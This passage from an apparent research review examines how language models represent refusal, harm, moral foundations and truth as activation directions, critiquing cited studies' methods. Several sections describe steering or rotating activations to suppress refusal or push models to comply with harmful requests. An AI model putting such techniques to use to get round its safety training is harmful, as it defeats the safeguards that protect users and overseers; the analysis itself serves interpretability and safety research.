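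The cosines between refusal and judgment would not have predicted these patching results. Llama has the smallest cosine of the three models, 0.08, yet its refusal depends most on moral content. This is possible because the cosine compares the output directions of the two decisions, while patching tests what content they use as input, and two decisions can share inputs but have orthogonal outputs.

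It is too early to say why the families differ, because the four models vary in size, training data, tokenisation and whether they produce a reasoning trace, and each combination appears only once. Comparing chat models trained in different ways from the same pretrained model would remove most of these differences.

### Evidence from other research groups

The closest independent evidence comes from *SteeringSafety* (Siu, Crispino and colleagues, 2025), which tested several steering methods on Gemma-2 2B and the same versions of Llama and Qwen as above. Interventions against refusal often changed performance on short moral dilemmas, by as much as 26%. This is consistent with some dependence between refusal and moral judgment, but such interventions could also disrupt the models more generally. Siu and colleagues make no claim about the mechanism.

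The words that a refusal direction makes more likely offer another clue. Researchers can find them by multiplying the direction by the matrix that the model uses to score its next word. For one refusal steering vector, *What Drives Representation Steering?* (2026) lists "unethical" and "ethical" among the top 20 words. Most of the others concern the law, including "illegal", "prohibited", "lawful" and Chinese words for legality. The vector may represent rule-breaking more than immorality. It may also just reflect the wording of refusals, which often contain words like "illegal" or "unethical".

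The measured link between refusal and harm can depend on which refused requests researchers choose. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) computed one type of refusal direction by contrasting refused harmful requests with answered harmless ones, and another by contrasting refused and answered requests that were all harmless. The average cosine between directions of the two types was only about 0.10. Reblitz-Richardson's matched pairs also contrast harmful with harmless requests, so they can show how harm affects refusal of harmful requests, but not why a model refuses on other grounds.

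The label "moral" needs similar care. *Steering Vectors for Competing Ethical Frameworks Are Interchangeable* (2026) notes that a vector named after one ethical theory may carry ethical reasoning in general, because the examples used to build it differ from neutral text in both the theory they use and the presence of ethical reasoning. It recommends comparing such a vector with one built for a competing theory, not only with random vectors. A similar control for the moral subspace would be a subspace built from text that is emotional or concerns rules but has no moral content. If patching that subspace changed refusal and judgment just as much, the results above would reflect emotion or rules rather than ethics.

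## Case: different kinds of refusal

Chat models decline harmful requests, but they also decline when they lack the facts, when a question is too vague, or when someone asks for a drawing they can't produce. The studies above treat refusal as one concept with one direction. If each kind of refusal has its own direction, the angle between the refusal and harmfulness directions will depend on which refusals a researcher samples.

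### Eleven refusal directions

*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* compares eleven categories of request from four public data sets:

| Reason for declining | Categories |
|---|---|
| Safety or content policy | General safety, safety concerns, hate speech, help with crimes, inappropriate topics, unqualified professional advice |
| Limits of the model | Unsupported tasks, questions that treat the model as human |
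| Missing information | Incomplete requests, questions with no definite answer |
| No good reason (over-refusal) | XSTest |

The paper studies the chat versions of Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 7B. For each category, it computes the difference in mean activations between 32 requests that the model should decline and 32 harmless ones, at one of the last template tokens. The over-refusal label is misleading. An appendix describes the XSTest contrast as unsafe requests against harmless ones, so that direction should mostly represent harm.

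In Gemma, the cosine between the directions for two categories is typically 0.4 to 0.6, and several pairs are close to orthogonal. The directions form two clusters, one for safety and content policy and one for the model's limits and missing information. Noise explains little of the difference between categories, since directions from different samples of the same category have average cosines of 0.97 to 0.99. This check is weaker for hate speech and professional advice because they have only 50 prompts each, so any two samples of 32 prompts share at least 14.

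The typical cosine of about 0.5 is weak evidence that the categories share a refusal component, because subtracting a common neutral average can produce a cosine of 0.5 between unrelated concepts. Ten of the eleven categories draw their harmless requests from the same pool. Some pairs are nearly orthogonal, which suggests that the shared pool has a smaller effect here, unless those pairs involve XSTest, the only category with its own harmless requests.

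Differences in topic could give two categories quite different directions even if their refusal signal is the same. For example, requests for hate speech and requests to transcribe audio differ in much more than the reason for declining them.

### Refusals matched by topic

Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, avoid both problems by writing sets of four similar requests. For example, all four might ask how to find a phone number. One names a fictional person, so the model can't know the answer, and another names a real person whose number is private. The other two are controls, slightly edited versions of these requests that the model should answer. The final collection has 213 sets.

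In six models, the knowledge and safety refusal directions had a cosine of 0.70 to 0.79. This is higher than the typical value for the eleven categories, even though the two directions do not share a control group. Matching the topics probably removed differences unrelated to refusal. But Son and colleagues report the cosine from the layer where it was highest, and they don't compare it with a covariance-matched null. The controls could also increase the overlap if both edits tend to make the same change, such as replacing a person with an institution.

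The paper also reports that each direction has a projection of 0.92 to 0.95 onto a common direction, defined as the one halfway between the two. This projection follows from the cosine between the two directions, so it adds no evidence. For two unit vectors with cosine c, it is always √((1 + c)/2). Even two orthogonal directions would each have a projection of 0.71 onto the direction halfway between them. If the shared-component model holds, the common part accounts for a fraction c of each direction's squared length, which is 70 to 79% here.

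Probes can transfer better from one concept to another than in the reverse direction, a difference that cosine similarity can't show because it is symmetric. Probes trained on safety refusals classified 80 to 86% of the knowledge examples correctly, while probes trained on knowledge refusals classified only 58 to 63% of the safety examples correctly (chance is 50%). Probes trained on knowledge refusals may rely on a cue that safety refusals lack, such as an unfamiliar name. Part of the gap could also come from the probe's threshold, which may suit one kind of request better than the other.

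Son and colleagues propose that the model first commits to refusing and represents the reason in later layers. The shared direction and the later differences fit this account. But a similar direction in early layers might instead represent something that precedes both decisions, such as a general sign that the request is problematic.

### Refusals of harmless requests

Mistaken refusals seem to differ more from refusals of harmful requests. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* computes one direction by contrasting refused with answered harmful requests, and another by contrasting refused with answered harmless requests. The cosine between the two directions is 0.28. It would be close to 1 if refusal always added the same vector to the activation, because both contrasts would then recover that vector.

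These contrasts have no group of requests in common, so a shared neutral average can't explain the overlap. Noise doesn't explain the low cosine of 0.28, since correcting for it would raise the value only to about 0.3, based on cosines of 0.86 and 0.77 between the two halves of each contrast. But the contrasts probably also reflect how severe the harm is and how alarming the wording is, so the cosine between the refusal signals themselves could be higher.

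*Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) finds a similar difference. The directions for refusing harmful requests are consistent across tasks, while harmless requests that the model refuses lie among the answered requests for the same task. The second result comes from a two-dimensional plot at the layer where tasks differ most, so a refusal signal could still separate the refused requests from the answered ones along a dimension that the plot leaves out.

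### Why different directions can have the same effect

Despite their different angles, the eleven directions have similar effects when researchers use them for steering. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* tests each direction on 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests. In Gemma, stronger steering increased refusals of both:

| Steering strength | 10 | 30 | 60 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
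| **Six safety and policy directions** | | | | |
| Harmful requests refused | 93–97% | 97–99% | 99–100% | 100% |
| Harmless requests refused | 21–29% | 56–82% | 96–100% | 100% |
| **Four directions for limits and missing information** | | | | |
| Harmful requests refused | 89–95% | 91–96% | 94–100% | 98–100% |
| Harmless requests refused | 20–24% | 38–40% | 47–71% | 88–97% |

At the highest strength, nearly all the rates are close to 100%, so their agreement shows little. The middle strengths are more informative. The safety directions at strength 30 give roughly the same combination of refusals as the other directions at strength 60, so the two groups seem to follow the same trade-off at different strengths.

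A simple model predicts this. Suppose later layers compute a refusal score w · h from the activation h, and the model refuses when the score exceeds a threshold. Steering with strength α along a direction d changes the score to

w · (h + αd) = w · h + α(w · d)

Steering adds the same term for every request, so it has the same effect as lowering the threshold. Any direction with a positive w · d will produce the same combinations of refusals on harmful and harmless requests, though a direction with a smaller w · d needs more strength to reach them.

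For example, let w = (1, 0, 0), and take the directions (0.71, 0.71, 0) and (0.71, 0, 0.71). Their cosine similarity is 0.5, but both raise the refusal score by 0.71. So does (0.71, −0.71, 0), which is orthogonal to the first direction. The second and third coordinates don't affect whether the model refuses, but they can affect what it writes.

The shared trade-off is therefore evidence that the different kinds of refusal affect a common decision, but refusal rates alone don't show whether they share a representation before that decision or have independent ones. A table of how each direction affects refusals of each of the eleven kinds of request would be more informative. If a direction for incomplete requests mainly increased refusals of incomplete requests, a single refusal score would not be enough to explain the effect.

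The weak-steering results should also be read with caution. According to the paper, the test set was chosen so that each model refuses half of the harmless requests without steering. Yet Gemma refused only 20 to 29% of them under weak steering towards refusal, and a table for Llama lists 26% without steering. The test conditions may have differed from those used to choose the requests.

The directions also seem to change how the model declines. The paper gives one example reply for each direction, to either a question about how to steal money from an old lady or "Why did you hit me?" With the direction for incomplete requests, the model replied that it didn't understand and needed more context. With the direction for questions that treat the model as human, it replied that it was an AI without feelings, and with the direction for professional advice, that it was not a lawyer. Some of these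 differences could come from the questions, since a model might ask for more context after "Why did you hit me?" even without steering. To test how reliable the differences are, people could try to guess the direction from many unlabelled answers to the same question.

Suppressing the safety direction also left some of the non-safety refusals in place, which suggests that they depend on additional signals.

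The paper uses sparse autoencoders to look for what the categories of refusal have in common. For each category, it ranks features by how much more often they are active on refused harmful requests than on answered harmless ones, and keeps the top 1,000. At layer 20 of Gemma, 517 of the autoencoder's 16,384 features appear in all eleven lists. The paper calls these a shared core and describes other features as specific to particular kinds of refusal.

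Some of this overlap may come from the method. Only about 1,435 features appear in any list, so any two lists of 1,000 must share at least 565, and two drawn at random from those features would share about 700. The actual pairs share 767 to 977. Reusing the same harmless requests could also make the lists more similar. Building lists for unrelated topics with those same requests could show how much of the core concerns refusal.

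### Components of safety training

Another approach is to examine how safety training changes a model's activations. Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Dimensions of LLM Alignment*, trained a Llama 3 8B chat model to refuse harmful requests presented in misleading ways, such as through fiction or role-play. For each layer, they fitted a matrix W and a constant b so that Wx + b predicts the activation after training from the activation x before it. The predicted change is then

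(W − I)x + b

where I is the identity matrix, which leaves x unchanged. To divide this change into components, Pan and colleagues used singular value decomposition, which writes any matrix as a sum:

W − I = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each term moves the activation along the unit vector u by σ times the activation's component along the unit vector v. The terms are ordered from largest σ to smallest. Pan and colleagues study the vectors v, the directions that the change depends on, rather than the vectors u, the directions in which the activations move.

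They report one dominant component that predicts refusal in later layers, and several smaller ones. To interpret the components, they traced which words in a prompt contributed most to each. At layer 14, the dominant component responded to words about the harmful subject, another to words such as "imagine" and "fictional", and another to mentions of ChatGPT, which are common in role-play prompts. These components reflect a request's content and framing, whereas the eleven directions above come from different reasons to decline a request.

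The smaller components also seem to affect the later refusal signal. In Pan and colleagues' example, the fiction component at layer 14 contributed negatively to the dominant component at layer 25, while the ChatGPT component contributed positively. Intervening on the smaller components also changed refusal. So these directions do not act independently, even though they are orthogonal at one layer.

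Their orthogonality says nothing about whether the concepts are orthogonal, because singular value decomposition always returns orthogonal vectors. Suppose training strengthens harmfulness along a = (1, 0) and role-play along b = (0.6, 0.8), which have a cosine of 0.6. The matrix for this change is

aaᵀ + bbᵀ =

| | |
|---|---|
| 1.36 | 0.48 |
| 0.48 | 0.64 |

Its components are (0.89, 0.45), with σ = 1.6, and (0.45, −0.89), with σ = 0.4. They are orthogonal, although the concepts are not. The dominant component points along a + b, halfway between harmfulness and role-play, and the other points along a − b, so neither matches an original concept. A researcher who named the dominant component after harmfulness would overlook that it has the same cosine, 0.89, with role-play.

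The decomposition can still show how many dimensions the fitted change needs. Pan and colleagues count the components required to reach a chosen share of the sum of the squared σ values. This number depends on the training method. When they trained the model on example answers, one component was enough in each of the first ten layers, and the number peaked around layer 20 before falling back to one at the last layer. It kept rising through the later layers when they trained on pairs of better and worse answers instead. They expect more varied training data to increase the number.

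Pan and colleagues also compared the components with a refusal direction computed from the activations. Its cosine with each of the first 100 components was close to zero, but some components predicted refusal almost as well as it did. They suggest that the refusal direction combines several safety features, which is possible, but the individual cosines don't establish it. If the direction were a weighted sum of 100 orthogonal components, its squared cosines with them would add up to 1, and the typical cosine would be 0.1. If each cosine were 0.02, the squares would add up to 0.04, and 96% of the direction's squared length would lie outside the components. Reporting the sum of the squared cosines would distinguish these cases.

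### Rotating activations in a plane

An unsigned research note describes an experiment that rotated a model's activations in a plane containing a refusal direction. The model refused outright between about −20 and 100 degrees. From 110 to 160 degrees, it answered with a warning. From 290 to 330 degrees, it suggested an ethical alternative, such as learning about ethical hacking when asked for a program to break into a network. The note proposes that the axis perpendicular to refusal represents, or at least overlaps with, a related concept, perhaps harmfulness or ethicalness. More generally, it suggests that refusal and these concepts may lie in a two-dimensional space.

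Vu and Nguyen (2025) use a version of this method in *Angular Steering*. They compute the difference in mean activations between harmful and harmless requests at many points in the model and choose the direction most similar to the others as the first axis. For the second, they take the top principal component of all these directions and remove the part parallel to the first axis. Both axes therefore come from the same contrast, without examples of a second concept. The second axis describes how the supposed refusal direction changes from layer to layer.

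In one example, Qwen2.5 7B refused at 20 degrees, hesitated before answering at 100, answered directly at 200 and redirected the request at 300. Across 104 harmful requests, five of the six models followed a broadly similar pattern, and the effect was weakest in Gemma 2 9B.

These answers suggest that more than one signal affects the model's behaviour. Rotation to an angle θ gives the activation the coordinates (r cos θ, r sin θ) in the plane, where r is the length of its projection onto the plane. If refusal is strongest at an angle φ, the refusal reading is

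r cos(θ − φ)

In the research note, the middle of the refusal range is 40 degrees. The refusal reading is zero at both 130 and 310 degrees, which are perpendicular to that direction. But the model gave a warning at one angle and an ethical alternative at the other, so the perpendicular coordinate seems to affect the answer.

But this doesn't show that the perpendicular coordinate represents ethicalness. A direction can overlap with many concepts, including harmfulness, helpfulness and a cautious tone, and a large rotation can make even a small overlap matter. Ethical language also isn't specific to the redirecting angle. In Vu and Nguyen's example, the refusal at 20 degrees also calls the request unethical and offers to help with a legitimate website.

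The second axis could reflect harmfulness if the directions represent harmfulness in some layers and refusal in others. It could also reflect layer-to-layer changes in how the model represents the same concept. In a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, rotation over part of the circle reduced accuracy on general benchmarks. Vu and Nguyen attribute this to other features that overlap with the plane, and they describe their choice of plane as heuristic.

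Vu and Nguyen used random planes as a control, and these had little or no effect on refusal in five of six models. This shows that the chosen plane matters, but a random plane contains neither of its axes, so the control doesn't show that the particular second axis matters. A better control would keep the refusal axis and replace the second axis with a random direction, scaled to match how much activations normally vary along the axis it replaces. If the model still gave warnings on one side and ethical alternatives on the other, the pattern would not depend on their choice of second axis.

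Vu and Nguyen's experiment doesn't test the two-dimensional hypothesis, because they don't compute separate directions for harmfulness and ethicalness. Any two directions lie in a plane, so a test would need both of those and a refusal direction.

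## Case: kinds of harm and moral foundations

Phishing and hate speech are kinds of harm, and loyalty and fairness are moral concerns. Such families are useful for studying shared subspaces because each has many members with an obvious reason to overlap. The hierarchical account predicts that each narrow concept's direction combines a component for the broad concept with one of its own. A study of harm found that the shared component accounts for nearly everything, but a study of moral concepts found that most of each direction is separate.

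### Fifty-five kinds of harm

Shah, Angeline and colleagues (2025), in *Death by a Thousand Directions*, trained one linear probe for each of the 55 kinds of harmful request in the CatQA data set, such as employment scams and racial hate. CatQA has eleven categories of harm, each divided into five subcategories. They trained each probe to distinguish ten harmful requests in one subcategory from ten ordinary instructions in Alpaca, a general data set. The main experiments used Llama-3.1 8B, with a replication on Qwen2 7B. The activations were the outputs of each layer's attention component, not the residual stream.

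Shah and colleagues combined the 55 weight vectors into a matrix and used its singular values to count the dimensions needed to capture a chosen share of the vectors' total squared length. With a threshold of 95%, this count, which they call the effective rank, was 1 in every layer of Llama except the second-to-last. They therefore call the harmfulness subspace low-rank. Qwen2 showed a similar pattern, but reached rank 1 only at lower thresholds.

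The paper plots rank against the threshold without listing the singular values, but we can work out what a rank of 1 implies about how similar the weight vectors are. If they all have length 1, the largest eigenvalue of their cosine matrix is at least 0.95 × 55 = 52.25, so the matrix's squared entries sum to at least 52.25² ≈ 2,730. Subtracting the 55 ones on the diagonal and dividing by the other 2,970 entries gives an average squared cosine of at least 0.90. Two probes for different kinds of harm would therefore typically have a cosine of about 0.95 or more, which is an angle of about 18 degrees or less. The actual vectors were not scaled to length 1, so longer ones affect the rank more.

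### Whether the safe examples explain the single dimension

All 55 probes seem to use the same ten Alpaca instructions as safe examples, which can make unrelated directions look similar. If each probe direction is g + pᵢ, where g is everything that separates CatQA from Alpaca and the parts pᵢ specific to each probe are orthogonal and equally long, then a cosine of 0.95 requires g to be about 4.4 times as long as each pᵢ, since 4.4² / (4.4² + 1) ≈ 0.95. g includes harmfulness, but also differences in style and length between the two data sets and anything unusual about the ten safe instructions.

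The training method makes this more likely. Shah and colleagues trained their probes on the activations at every token, so even a word like "how" is labeled harmful if it appears in a CatQA request. A probe can then do well by learning which data set a token comes from.

Several of the paper's other results suggest that the probes learned more than harm:

- When Shah and colleagues ranked words by how strongly they activated each probe, the top ten for weapons (at layer 16) and data theft (at layer 19) had nine words in common, including "the", "Halifax" and "spokesman".
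- The probes were right about 90% of the time on held-out data. Combined into one classifier and tested on other harmful requests and on maths problems, they averaged only 65%.
- Clusters of the 55 directions did not match CatQA's eleven categories. The adjusted Rand index, which is 1 for a perfect match and about 0 for chance, averaged 0.0003 across layers. Spyware and ransomware should be more alike than spyware and retirement planning, so this is in effect a failed positive control. The private parts of the directions may be mostly noise.

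Shah and colleagues also removed the original probe directions from the activations and trained new probes. The new probes were still about 87% accurate, and in every layer a single dimension captured at least 84% of their squared length. The two data sets therefore differ along at least two directions, and each round of training found mainly one of them. This means a set of probes can have a rank of 1 even when the activations contain information about harm along other directions.

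The paper reports neither a null nor a control with harmless topics, so it doesn't rule out the shared contrast as the cause of the low rank. A suitable control would train 55 probes for topics such as gardening and chess against the same ten instructions. If those probes also had an effective rank of 1, we could infer little about harm from the low rank. The control would also help reveal other possible causes, such as a few very large activation coordinates or identical starting weights for all the probes.

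Steering along the dominant direction nearly eliminated harmful answers in Llama, with a small loss of general accuracy, and reduced them in Qwen2. Shah and colleagues don't compare this effect with that of random directions. They describe the steering as moving away from harmfulness, which is hard to reconcile with the finding of Zhao and colleagues that strengthening harmfulness makes models refuse. Shah and colleagues may have reversed the direction's sign, since singular value decomposition doesn't determine which end is harmful and they don't explain how they chose.

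### Kinds of harm with matched requests

In *The Role of Fine-grained Harm Signals in LLM Safety*, Park, Jeong and colleagues (2026) studied CatQA's eleven main categories with a better-matched contrast. For each category, they used 100 pairs of similar requests, such as claiming a tax refund with a stolen ID and filing for one's own. They computed differences in means at the last instruction token in Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B.

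They also computed a general harm direction from pairs pooled across all categories. They then subtracted from each category direction its projection onto this general direction, and called the remainder a category residual. If kinds of harm differed only by noise, steering along any residual should have about the same effect.

When Park, Jeong and colleagues steered three models with each category's residual and asked whether harmless requests could cause harm, the residuals for adult content and for hate and violence produced the most "Certainly" answers in every model. Several others, including those for malware and fraud, had little effect. The order of the categories by effect was nearly the same in each model, with rank correlations of 0.89 to 0.97.

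This test had no random-direction control, so the size of the effects is uncertain. But the residuals within each model all had the same length, so general disruption doesn't easily explain why some worked and others didn't. Park, Jeong and colleagues conclude that some residuals carry harmfulness beyond the topic of the category. The strongest residuals could also represent something narrower, such as taboo language, and that would produce the same order in every model.

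The residuals' effects on refusal followed a somewhat different order from their effects on harm judgments. In Qwen2.5, the residual for hate and violence raised the share of "Certainly" answers by 60.6 percentage points but made the model refuse only 1.0% of harmless requests. The residual for illegal activity raised "Certainly" answers by 5.1 points but made the model refuse 7.1% of harmless requests. If every residual acted through one common signal, the residual with the larger effect on harm judgments should also have the larger effect on refusal. However, the refusal rates amount to about one and seven requests out of 100, so this reversal could be chance.

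These results are evidence against a purely one-dimensional family, but they don't show how large the category-specific parts of the directions are. Park, Jeong and colleagues scaled every residual to the same length before steering, so a residual that is tiny in normal activations could still have a large effect. They don't report the cosines between the category directions, which would settle how large these parts are. They kept only pairs in which the model refused the harmful request and answered the harmless one, so the directions may partly represent refusal. Zhao and colleagues also found that harmfulness directions differ between categories, more clearly in Llama 3 and Qwen2 than in Llama 2.

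In another experiment, Park, Jeong and colleagues added a residual at one layer and measured how closely activations in later layers aligned with general harm. Most residuals increased this alignment more than random directions did, even though they were orthogonal to general harm at the layer where they were added. The researchers suggest that later layers transform the residual into general harm. A simpler possible explanation is that the residual stream carries the added vector forward while the general harm direction changes from layer to layer. A residual orthogonal to harm at layer 10 may then overlap with the harm direction at layer 15 without any computation in between. Measuring the cosine between the residual and the later harm directions would distinguish these explanations.

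### Six moral foundations

Reblitz-Richardson found a very different geometry for the six categories of moral foundations theory. The probe for each category learned to separate 32 moral sentences from neutral sentences matched in topic, length and grammar. The average cosine between the six probe directions was 0.22 to 0.27 across the layers of OLMo-2 1B, and every cosine was positive.

The results were similar in two larger models, with averages of 0.19 to 0.24 in OLMo-2 7B and 0.22 to 0.29 in OLMoE, which sends each token through a few of its many subnetworks. All three models come from the same developer and have similar training data, so these results are limited evidence about other model families.

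The largest eigenvalue of the cosine matrix makes up an average of 37.9% of the total across the middle and late layers, compared with 17.9% for random directions. The shared-component model gives a similar share, 37.5%, for six directions with cosines of 0.25.

This agreement mostly restates the average cosine. The other five eigenvalues are a stricter test, because the model predicts that they are all equal. We calculated them from the published cosines for two layers with the same average cosine, 0.262:

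| | Shared-component model | Layer 7 | Layer 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Range of cosines | All 0.26 | 0.19 to 0.33 | 0.14 to 0.42 |
| Largest eigenvalue | 2.31 | 2.32 | 2.34 |
| Average of the other five | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| Standard deviation of the other five | 0 | 0.08 | 0.14 |

The model fits layer 7 well and layer 15 less well, although the largest eigenvalue is almost the same in both. By the last layer, some foundations have moved closer together and others further apart. Authority has a cosine of 0.42 with loyalty and 0.39 with liberty, but only 0.17 with care. A single shared component can't explain these differences.

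The directions for the moral foundations overlap but aren't confined to a few dimensions. About 38% of their total squared length lies along one dimension, and the rest is spread fairly evenly over the other five. The effective dimension of 5 that Reblitz-Richardson reports doesn't establish this pattern, because random directions also reach 5.

The overlap develops during pretraining. In OLMo-2 1B, the average cosine was 0.06 before training, rose to 0.34 after 5,000 steps, and then fell slowly to 0.29 by step 36,000. This fits the co-occurrence account, which predicts that related concepts overlap before any safety training. The slow decline suggests that the model later learned to distinguish the foundations better.

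### How the neutral texts change the cosines

The average cosine depends heavily on how researchers compute the directions. Reblitz-Richardson's experiments include several combinations:

| Directions | Neutral texts | Method | Average cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six non-moral concepts, layer 7 | Matched | Probe | 0.01 |
| Six foundations, layer 0 | Matched | Probe | 0.22 |
| Six foundations, layer 7 | Matched | Probe | 0.26 |
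| Six foundations, layer 0 | Matched | Difference in means | 0.41 |
| Six non-moral concepts, layer 7 | Shared | Probe | 0.53 |
| Six foundations from published vignettes, OLMo-2 7B | Shared | Difference in means | 0.62 |

With shared neutral texts, even non-moral concepts overlap more than the foundations did with matched ones.

Reblitz-Richardson also reports that cosines rise when the neutral texts accidentally contain moral content, but gives no figures from before and after the texts were improved. If the neutral texts are simply subtracted, the effect should depend on which moral content they contain. Suppose the shared component accounts for 26% of each direction's squared length. If the neutral texts contained a third of the shared moral content, subtracting them would shrink that component and lower the cosine to about 0.14. If they instead contained a third of what is specific to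 each foundation, the cosine would rise to about 0.44, because the directions would lose some of what distinguishes them. The reported rise therefore suggests that the poorer neutral texts contained too much of the subject matter specific to each foundation.

The vignettes in the last row are short descriptions of moral violations that psychologists wrote and tested on people. Reblitz-Richardson attributes their high average cosine to the small sample of five vignettes per foundation, but independent noise from a small sample would lower the cosines. A more likely cause is that the vignettes share a style that the neutral texts lack.

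The vignettes also raise doubts about what the directions represent. The care direction from the vignettes had a cosine of only 0.19 with the care direction from the original sentences, and the cosines for the other foundations ranged from 0.07 to 0.21. Directions for different foundations within the same data set had a higher average cosine. Noise from the small sample must explain some of the mismatch. Showing that the directions represent foundations rather than data sets would require each direction to match its counterpart in the other data set better than it matches the other five there. Reblitz-Richardson doesn't report that comparison.

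### The clusters that the theory predicts

Moral foundations theory divides the six foundations into two sets. Care, fairness and liberty protect individuals, while loyalty, authority and sanctity bind people into groups. If models had the same structure, cosines between the foundations' directions would be higher within each set than between the sets.

Reblitz-Richardson found no sign of this at any layer. In OLMo-2 1B, the average cosine within the groups never differed from the average between them by more than 0.014, while the cosines of individual pairs in layer 7 differed by up to 0.14. The significance test adds little, because there are only ten ways to divide six foundations into two groups of three, which makes the smallest possible p-value 0.10, above the usual threshold of 0.05.

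Care and sanctity shared a cluster at 10 of 16 layers, more than any other pair. Reblitz-Richardson suggests that both concern protection, whether of people from harm or of sacred things from degradation. But their cosine similarity is below the average in all three layers for which the paper prints the full matrix. Clustering algorithms have to assign every item to a cluster, so care and sanctity may share one because neither fits well with the other foundations.

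Yu and colleagues conclude that models represent moral foundations as highly separable directions, and that this supports theories with several moral foundations over theories that reduce morality to harm. But their method can't test whether the foundations share a component. They computed each direction by contrasting one foundation with the others or with violations of social norms. Contrasting each foundation with the others removes whatever they all share, just as subtracting the overall average does. Their directions could therefore separate the foundations even if each foundation's representation were mostly a general signal for harm.

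The separation was also modest in some cases. Yu and colleagues tested the directions on Reddit posts that people had labelled by foundation, and in the weakest cases, a post about a foundation may have had only slightly more than a 55% chance of scoring higher than a comparison post.

### Values arranged in a circle

Human values may have a more clearly low-dimensional geometry. Schwartz's theory arranges them in a circle, with compatible values such as benevolence and universalism close together and conflicting ones such as benevolence and achievement on opposite sides. *Steering Geometry* (2026) found that steering vectors for compatible values have high cosine similarity, while those for conflicting values have low or negative similarity.

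*Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression* (2025) computed ten value directions, each capturing what a model's unprompted and prompted expressions of a value have in common. The first two principal components explained 72.5% of the variance and arranged the values in clusters consistent with the theory. Ten orthogonal directions would give about 22% after centring, so the values lie much closer to a plane than chance would predict, though not entirely in one.

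A circle differs from the geometry of the moral foundations, whose cosines are all positive. But centring removes any component that all ten values share, so the values could form a circle and still have a large component in common. The result also depends on the contrast set. If a researcher computes the direction for benevolence by contrasting it with achievement, the two values will have opposite directions whether or not the model represents them that way.

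### Why harm and morality gave different answers

The number of concepts doesn't explain why the harm directions had a rank of 1. If there were 55 moral concepts with pairwise cosines of 0.26, the largest eigenvalue would be 1 + 54 × 0.26 = 15.04, or 27% of the total. Reaching 95% of the total would take 52 dimensions.

The choice of threshold doesn't explain it either. Shah and colleagues used 95% without centring, and Reblitz-Richardson used 90% after centring. Six uncentred directions with cosines of 0.26 need all six dimensions to reach either threshold.

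Both studies used linear probes, but Shah and colleagues trained theirs with a learning rate ten times smaller. Early in training, a probe's weights tend to move along the difference in means, so their probes may have stayed closer to that direction, which would raise the cosines. But in OLMo-2 1B, using differences in means instead of probes only raised the average cosine from 0.22 to 0.41, so this effect alone probably can't account for a cosine of 0.95.

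The choice of neutral texts most likely explains why the harm directions overlap more than the moral foundations do. Reblitz-Richardson gave every moral sentence its own neutral match, while Shah and colleagues compared every kind of harm with the same few instructions from another data set. Sharing neutral texts raised the average cosine of non-moral concepts to 0.53, and differences in style between data sets could raise it further. Some of the overlap may still be real, since kinds of harm could have more in common than moral foundations do. The matched pairs from Park, Jeong and colleagues would allow a direct test. If the eleven harm directions computed from those pairs also had cosines near 0.95, shared neutral texts could not be the reason.

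## Case: truth, emotion and evaluative meaning

In the studies of harm and refusal, researchers mostly computed directions first and counted dimensions afterwards, so the count could be a result of using a shared contrast set or a convenient threshold. Researchers would have stronger evidence if they first predicted the shared dimensions, tested that prediction on examples not used to find them, and then checked that changing the model along those dimensions changed its behaviour as predicted. Research on truth, emotion and everyday evaluations such as "kind" or "cruel" comes closer to this standard, partly because psychologists had described the main dimensions of emotion and evaluation long before language models existed.

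### Why truth probes failed on negated statements

A truth probe is a classifier that uses a model's activations to tell whether a statement is true. Researchers trained some early probes only on affirmative statements, such as "The city of Bhopal is in India." Levinstein and Herrmann found that one of these probes failed on statements containing "not". They concluded that it had learned something that merely correlated with truth in its training data.

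Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, explained this failure with two directions, which we call g and q. They approximate the activation for a statement as

activation ≈ topic average + τg + τpq

where τ is 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and p is 1 for affirmative statements and −1 for negated ones. The general truth direction g points from false to true for both kinds of statement. The polarity-sensitive direction q points from false to true for affirmative statements and from true to false for negated ones.

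The truth direction for affirmative statements is therefore g + q, and the one for negated statements is g − q. If g is (1, 0) and q is (0, 1), these are (1, 1) and (1, −1), which are orthogonal. A probe trained only on affirmative statements then performs at chance on negated ones. The first coordinate still separates true from false in both cases, so the cosine of zero does not show that the model has two unrelated notions of truth.

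The product τp is 1 whenever the statement would be true without the word "not", so it is 1 for both "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France". The polarity-sensitive direction q may therefore represent whether Paris and France belong together, before the model takes the negation into account.

This formula would always fit affirmative and negated statements about a single topic, so the plane is informative only if the same two directions work for many topics and for other kinds of statement.

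### How much of truth lies in the plane

Bürger and colleagues used statements on six topics, including the locations of cities, the meanings of Spanish words and the symbols of chemical elements. They took activations from layer 12 of LLaMA3 8B at the last token of each statement. They estimated the two directions from five topics and tested them on the sixth.

They measured success with the AUROC, the probability that a random true statement has a higher reading than a random false one. It is 1 for perfect separation, 0.5 for chance and 0 if the order is fully reversed. On the left-out topics, the general direction had an AUROC near 1 for both affirmative and negated statements. The polarity-sensitive direction had an AUROC near 1 for affirmative statements and near 0 for negated ones, as the formula predicts.

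They also ran a principal component analysis on the average activations for true and false statements, after subtracting each data set's overall average. This kind of centring usually hides a shared component, but it doesn't here because each data set has equal numbers of true and false statements. The two centred averages are therefore exact opposites, and the line between them is the truth direction for that data set.

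For affirmative statements, the first component explained about 60% of the variance, compared with 17% for six unrelated directions of equal length. In the shared-component model, 60% corresponds to a cosine of about 0.52 between topics, since (1 + 5 × 0.52) / 6 ≈ 0.60. Including negated statements gives twelve directions. The first two components then explained over 60% of the variance, while two components would also explain 17% if the directions were unrelated and of equal length. These components had cosines of 0.98 with g and 0.97 with q.

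The rest of the variance, up to 40%, lies outside the plane. Bürger and colleagues removed the plane from the activations and trained a new probe on statements about cities. The probe still separated true from false statements about cities but failed on other topics. So the topics share two main dimensions, but each topic's truth direction also has a topic-specific component.

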